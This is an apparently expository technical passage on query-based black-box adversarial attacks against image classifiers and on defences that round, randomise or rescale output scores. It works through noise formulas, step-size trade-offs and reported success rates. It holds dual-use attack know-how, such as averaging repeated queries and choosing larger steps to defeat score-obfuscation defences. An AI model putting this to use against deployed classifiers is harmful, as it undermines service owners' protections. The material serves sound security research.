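Guessing sign vectors at random is a hopeless way to reach even modest agreement. Liu and colleagues bound the number of random vectors needed to find one whose cosine with the gradient is at least $\zeta$, with failure probability $\delta$:

$$m \ge -(\ln \delta)\,e^{C d \zeta^2}, \qquad C \ge 1.$$

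For a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and a 50% chance of success, this gives $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ random guesses with $C = 1$ (the printed value, $1.5^{13}$, is a misprint). The bound is loose, and a normal approximation gives about 50 million. With score-based access, the signs of an ordinary estimate from about 48 random directions reach the same cosine. Even weak slope measurements are therefore far more useful than picking the best of many guesses.

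DPAttack starts from a pattern based on the image's frequency content and flips signs in blocks that follow this pattern. In the paper that introduced it, the cosine between its search direction and the true gradient sign stayed higher on 1,000 ImageNet images than the cosines for two earlier sign searches, HRayS and ADBA. Success rates followed the same order on 200 images, with ResNet-50 as the target and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. With 100 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 66.0% of images, ADBA on 49.5% and HRayS on 25.0%. With 1,000 queries, the gaps shrank, and the rates were 97.5%, 93.5% and 89.5%.

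Results for the starting patterns also support a link between accuracy and attack success. Of the patterns tested on ResNet-50, DPAttack's had the highest agreement with the gradient sign. It changed the class at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise.

Better sign agreement at the start doesn't always lead to more successes. Liu and colleagues combined ADBA's search with different starting patterns on a vision transformer, with a budget of 500 queries. The frequency-based pattern and a vector of all plus signs each succeeded on 75.5% of images, and a start taken from another image succeeded on 76.5%. The search may have had enough queries to make up for a poor start, or the patterns may have differed less on this network than on ResNet-50. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary sign agreement while keeping the search method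 fixed, and record both agreement and success for each image.

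## What happens when the scores are rounded, noisy or rescaled

Score-based attacks compare the scores of nearly identical inputs, so they often depend on differences in the third or fourth decimal place. A model's owner can alter those decimals without retraining the model, and a user who only wants the predicted class may never notice. The attacker's estimate is more sensitive because a finite difference divides any error in the scores by the small step $h$, which magnifies it.

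### How many repeats it takes to recover a slope

Suppose every measured value of $S$ contains an independent error with mean zero and variance $v$. A central difference subtracts two such values and divides by $2h$, so the variance of the slope is

$$\frac{v + v}{(2h)^2} = \frac{v}{2h^2}.$$

Measuring the same pair $R$ times and averaging divides this by $R$. The attacker gets the sign right about 98% of the time if the slope $g_i$ is twice the standard deviation of the average, which requires

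$$R = \frac{2v}{h^2 g_i^2}.$$

Halving the slope or the step quadruples the number of repeats. For a typical score error of 0.01 ($v = 0.0001$), the slope of 0.04 estimated earlier for an MNIST digit and a third derivative of 1, the formula gives:

| $h$ | Pairs needed for one slope | Error from curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 12.5 million | negligible |
| 0.001 | 125,000 | negligible |
| 0.01 | 1,250 | 0.00002 |
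| 0.1 | 13 | 0.0017 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.015 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.17 |

A larger step therefore saves an enormous number of queries until the curvature error, $M_3h^2/6$, becomes comparable to the slope. At $h = 1$ it is four times the slope. Minimising the sum of the squared curvature error and the noise variance gives

$$h = \left(\frac{3\sqrt{v/R}}{M_3}\right)^{1/3},$$

which is the earlier formula for the best central step, with the standard deviation of the averaged score in place of the largest possible error $e$. For one pair and $v = 0.0001$, the best step is about 0.31.

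Directions that change every pixel suffer much less from noise, because they change the score more. With entries of +1 or −1 and a gradient of length $G$, noise adds one term to the cosine formula:

$$\cos\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{d + q - 1 + d\,v/(2h^2G^2)}}.$$

On the MNIST example with $h = 0.01$, using 1,568 queries to test 784 random directions gives a cosine of about 0.65, but using them to test the 784 single pixels gives only 0.06. Without noise, the single-pixel estimate would have been nearly exact.

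The formula also shows that repeating a measurement often wastes queries. Let $\rho = v/(2h^2G^2)$, and suppose the attacker can measure $n$ pairs, where $n$ is far smaller than $d$. Measuring each direction $R$ times leaves $n/R$ directions and a squared cosine of about $n/(d(R + \rho))$, which is largest at $R = 1$. Measuring a new direction averages out the noise just as much as repeating an old one, and it also adds information about the gradient.

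### Rounding

Rounding hides a change completely if both scores round to the same number. Take the earlier two-coordinate example as a two-class model that returns probabilities with two decimals. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the class to be raised has a probability of about 0.20. The attacker measures the slope along the first coordinate, whose true value is 2.75:

| $h$ | Probabilities before rounding | After rounding | Estimated slope |
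|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2023 and 0.2014 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2528 and 0.1630 | 0.25 and 0.16 | 2.80 |

Near a probability of 0.20, a change of 0.01 in the probability changes $S$ by about 0.06. If a trial with $h = 0.001$ straddled a rounding threshold, the estimated slope would be about 31 instead of zero. The small step is useless in either case, but rounding barely affects the large step.

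When scores are rounded, confident predictions are harder to attack. Rounding to two decimals turns any probability below 0.005 into 0.00, whose logarithm is minus infinity. In a two-class model, this happens whenever the original class leads by more than about 5.3 logits, and the attacker sees no change until a perturbation narrows the lead to that level.

Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of rounding class probabilities to two decimal places on MNIST. Without rounding, the one-step attack with the logit difference succeeded on 92.9% of images. With rounding, it failed on every image at $h = 0.01$ and succeeded on 7% at $h = 1.0$. The cross-entropy version reached 11% at the larger step, perhaps because it uses only the probability of the original class, while the logit difference also uses the logarithm of another class's probability, which may have been rounded to zero. Changing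 random groups of 100 pixels together raised the 11% to 19%, and iterating raised it to 28%, the highest rate they report with rounding.

The perturbation sizes suggest that most estimates were zero. With rounding, the one-step attack using the logit difference had an average L2 perturbation of 0.55, compared with 6.1 without rounding. If the attack changes either nearly all pixels or none in each image, it changed about 9% of the images and fooled the network on most of those.

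Bhagoji and colleagues knew of no commercial service that used this defence, and they warned that it could severely limit what legitimate users can do with the probabilities. Rounding can change the network's decisions only when rounded scores tie, so the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker might find them another way.

### Noise added to the probabilities

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each returned probability. The logarithm in $S$ magnifies this noise for unlikely classes, since an error of $\sigma$ in a probability $p$ changes $\log p$ by about $\sigma/p$. If the rival's probability and $\sigma$ are both 0.001, the error in $S$ is around 1. At ZOO's step of 0.0001, this produces an error of about 7,000 in the slope. Some of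 the noisy probabilities are also negative, so they have no logarithm.

This explains why noise with a variance of only $10^{-6}$ blocked the standard ZOO attack in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. NES, which changes all pixels at once, was harder to stop. On 100 ImageNet images, its success rate fell from 100% to 73% at a variance of $10^{-4}$ and to 2% at $10^{-2}$.

Honest users lose accuracy when the noise lifts a rival above the top class. If the top class leads a rival by $\delta$ in probability, the chance of this is

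$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Khan and colleagues divide by the variance, $2\sigma^2$, where the formula requires the standard deviation, and this makes the noise look safer than it is. For a lead of 0.5 and a tolerated error of 1%, their formula allows a variance of 0.107, at which the rival would actually win about 14% of the time. The correct limit is about 0.023. The mistake doesn't affect their measured accuracy, which was the same as the undefended model's at a variance of $10^{-4}$.

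They also claimed that averaging doesn't help a black-box attacker. They argued that the logarithm of a noisy probability is biased, so averaging never removes the error. To a first approximation, though, this bias multiplies the slope of $\log p$ by $1 + \sigma^2/p^2$, which leaves its sign unchanged. An attacker can also average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because their mean converges to the true values. In an experiment they cited as further evidence, averaging up to 100 samples did not help ZOO. But 100 repeats reduce a slope error of 7,000 only to 700, so the experiment shows that 100 was too few for such a small step.

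*Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by an overlapping group, qualified the claim. The Newton version of ZOO succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against noise with a standard deviation of 1 when it averaged repeated answers. It did less well against stronger noise, which the group attributed to limits on how many queries they could run. Larger finite-difference steps on MNIST helped slightly against the defended network but greatly reduced the attack's success on the undefended one, so in this case there was little to gain from trading noise for bias.

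### Noise added to the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add the noise before the classifier sees the image. Each query $x$ becomes $x + \nu w$, where $w$ is a fresh Gaussian vector and $\nu$ sets the strength. If $S$ is linear near $x$, the resulting error in $S$ is $\nu\,g \cdot w$, with variance $\nu^2G^2$. Putting this into the noise term $\rho$ gives

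$$\rho = \frac{\nu^2G^2}{2h^2G^2} = \frac{\nu^2}{2h^2}.$$

An attack with paired random directions needs $1 + \nu^2/(2h^2)$ times as many directions to reach the same accuracy. The length of the gradient cancels out of this factor, which is the same for any network and image size. For $\nu = 0.02$, the factor is 201 at $h = 0.001$ and 3 at $h = 0.01$. Qin and colleagues' bounds on how fast an attack converges also depend on the ratio $\nu/h$. In their CIFAR-10 tests, NES almost never failed when $\nu$ and $h$ were both 0.01.

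If the attacker raises $h$ too far, the attack fails more often. On ImageNet, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender is also limited in how far it can raise $\nu$, because the classifier has to recognise the noisy image. At $\nu = 0.02$, accuracy on unattacked images fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet.

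Qin and colleagues evaluated the defence against attacks that used the best of several step sizes and up to ten repeats. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the success rates, converted from the failure rates they report, were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, input noise | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, input noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 95.0% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Running guess | 97% | 52.2% | 98% | 46.4% |
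| SignHunter | 97% | 77.4% | 97% | 68.6% |
| Square Attack | 98% | 88.4% | 100% | 89.9% |

The step matters a lot here. In a separate test with $h$ fixed at 0.001, NES failed on 48% of CIFAR-10 images without repeats, compared with 5% in the table. The two tests may have used different networks, but the gap is consistent with the factors of 201 and 3.

Repeats helped Square Attack on both datasets but helped NES only on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 queries per image on ImageNet and the same small step, going from one to ten repeats raised the failure rate of NES from 76.2% to 78.1%, as expected if new directions are more useful than repeated ones. The linear calculation doesn't predict the small improvement for NES on CIFAR-10. The failure rate of Square Attack on ImageNet fell from 35.3% to 17.1%. This method has to decide after each trial whether to keep a change, so wrong answers harm it more.

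Even with unlimited repeats, the noisy scores average to a blurred version of $S$ rather than $S$ itself. A random-direction estimator already follows a blurred version of this kind. Qin and colleagues take the remaining error in their bound as a sign that averaging has limited value. But the bound is an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that the attack must fail.

### Random rescaling

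The contrastive score cancels a shift common to both class scores, but not a factor that multiplies both. If the model multiplies all its logits by $c$, the attacker measures $cS$. A constant $c$ would be harmless, because it changes the length of the gradient and not its direction. If the factor is $c_1$ in one query and $c_2$ in the other, and $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the two true values, then

$$\frac{c_1S_+ - c_2S_-}{2h} = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2}\cdot\frac{S_+ - S_-}{2h} + \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2h}\cdot\frac{S_+ + S_-}{2}.$$

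The first term is the correct slope times the average factor. The second is an error of about $(c_1 - c_2)S/(2h)$. In the two-coordinate example, the correct slope is 2.75. With $S = -1.375$ and factors of 1.1 and 0.9, the error is about −1.4 at $h = 0.1$ and −138 at $h = 0.001$. The rescaling never changes the predicted class, because multiplying all logits by a positive number preserves their order.

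*Random Logit Scaling* uses rescaling as a defence by multiplying the logits by a new random factor for every query, drawn, for example, uniformly between 0.5 and 10 or between 0.5 and 1,000. This also misleads attacks that only compare scores. A candidate with $S = -1.375$ is better than one with $S = -1.6$, but if their factors are 5 and 1, the attacker sees −6.9 and −1.6 and prefers the worse candidate. A search that keeps the best score so far can get stuck on a candidate that scored well only because of its random factor.

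With up to 10,000 queries per image and an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, 0.5 to 10 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 to 1,000 | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% | 99.3% | 56.9% |
| ZOsignSGD | 94.6% | 64.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 48.5% |
| Running guess | 100% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 99.6% | 27.5% |
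| SignHunter | 100% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 100% | 21.4% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% | 100% | 48.5% |

NES did better than the size of the error would suggest. One likely reason is that the error is proportional to $S$, so it shrinks as the input approaches the decision boundary. Random perturbations of the full size alone also fool some networks on some images.

The collapse of the running guess may be due more to its settings than to the randomness. Widening the range from 10 to 1,000 makes the average factor about 95 times larger but raises the standard deviation only from 52% to 58% of the mean. The running guess is updated in proportion to the measured slope, with a learning rate chosen for ordinary scores, so the larger factors could push it to an extreme after a few queries. Its few successes with the wide range on CIFAR-10 took 4.4 queries on average. The experiments don't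 include a version tuned for the larger scores.

An attacker who knows about the defence and averages repeated answers succeeds much more often. When the factors ranged from 0.5 to 10, Square Attack on the same CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 40.5% of images without repeats, 55.5% with 10 repeats and 74.1% with 100. With the wide range, the rates were 36.3%, 42.5% and 73.2%. Successful attacks with 100 repeats took 2,000 to 2,200 queries on average, compared with 115 against the undefended network. Noise defences were less effective in the same test, where the attack succeeded on about 84% to 85% of images with 100 repeats.

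Rescaling makes the confidence scores less reliable for honest users. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. It rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrow range and to 4.5% with the wide one. The last figure is almost exactly the network's error rate of 4.47%, as expected if the model assigned nearly full confidence to every image. The wide range therefore preserves accuracy but leaves the confidence scores almost uninformative. *Random Logit Scaling* advises care in applications that depend on confidence, such as medical decisions.

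### Distortions that averaging cannot remove

A defence can avoid randomness and return the same false score every time, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information. An earlier defence of this kind, AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers, 2022), reshapes the margin, the lead of the top class over the runner-up, so that it appears to grow when it is really shrinking. Because this distortion is regular, an attacker who knows the general pattern can exploit it, as two groups have shown independently. Fu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a model with the wave-shaped version of AAA from 61.7% to 41.5%. In *Random Logit Scaling*, an adaptive version of Square Attack raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, although its successful attacks needed 2,946 queries on average instead of 115.

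Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense in response. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and each interval into narrow stretches that follow two different rules. If the true margin lies a distance $r$ above the bottom of its interval, the model reports the bottom of the interval plus one of these two amounts:

$$\beta\tau + (1-\beta)\,r \qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta\tau - \beta r,$$

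where $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first amount falls when the true margin falls, and the second rises. With $\tau = 8$, $\beta = 0.3$ and stretches a tenth of an interval long, an attacker who is making steady progress would see:

| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.90 |
| 4.9 | 0.93 |
| 4.5 | 5.55 |
| 4.4 | 5.48 |

A finite difference taken within one stretch gives a slope whose sign may be right or wrong, and one that crosses into the next stretch gives a meaningless jump. Reversing the direction of the attack doesn't fix this, because the attacker doesn't know which case applies.

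Fu and colleagues report that on ImageNet the defence kept more images correctly classified than AAA or random input noise, even under the most damaging adaptive attacks they tried. That is encouraging, but AAA-sine's designers also believed it could withstand adaptive attacks. The reported margin is never more than $\tau$ from the true one, so if the true margin changes by more than $2\tau$, the reported margin must change in the same direction. A larger $\tau$ hides more from the attacker but also makes the scores less accurate for other users. The predicted class stays the same, but if the scores are logits, an error of 8 in the margin changes the odds between the top two classes by a factor of about 3,000.

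Gradient Confusion, a wrapper by Javeri and colleagues, turns the recovered gradient away from the true one. More queries can reduce the uncertainty caused by noise, but if the false gradient is consistent, they only make the attacker more certain of the wrong direction. The wrapper also makes the probabilities less useful to people who rely on them, because they no longer show how the model's confidence responds to a change in the input.

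### Higher query cost or real robustness

A defence that alters scores but preserves the predicted class doesn't remove any adversarial examples, because the model still misclassifies the same inputs. Label-only and transfer attacks can still find them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their noise doesn't address transfer, and *Random Logit Scaling* concedes that enough repeated answers can cancel its randomness. Such a defence can still force an attacker to make more queries, which may be useful if the service charges for queries or looks for suspicious repetition.

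An attack's failure at a fixed query budget can be mistaken for robustness. In *Random Logit Scaling*, with factors from 0.5 to 10, the success rate rose only from 51.3% at 1,000 queries to 56.4% at 10,000. The search without averaging had probably got stuck, since averaging over 100 repeats raised the success of Square Attack to 74%. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that the flat curve is evidence of genuine robustness.

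In a more extreme case from Park and colleagues, the model itself learned to rescale its scores. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network with noise of standard deviation 100 added to its logits, then removed the noise. The network's accuracy was 88.1% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. They suggest that the cross-entropy attack got stuck in a local maximum. Training had also made the predicted class's logit about a hundred times larger than the others. With a gap that large, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero while the contrastive score still has a usable slope.

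Changing how the classifier responds to its input is different because it can move the decision boundary. After Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images, NES failed on 40.7% of images instead of 1%, even with no noise at query time. Adversarial training alone stopped Square Attack on 49.9% of images, with 89.5% accuracy on unattacked ones. Adding input noise with $\nu = 0.05$ raised the share to 73.0% and lowered the accuracy to 87.4%. Adversarial training protects the model without hiding the scores, but the additional 23 percentage points depend on noise, which Qin and colleagues tested against at most ten repeats.
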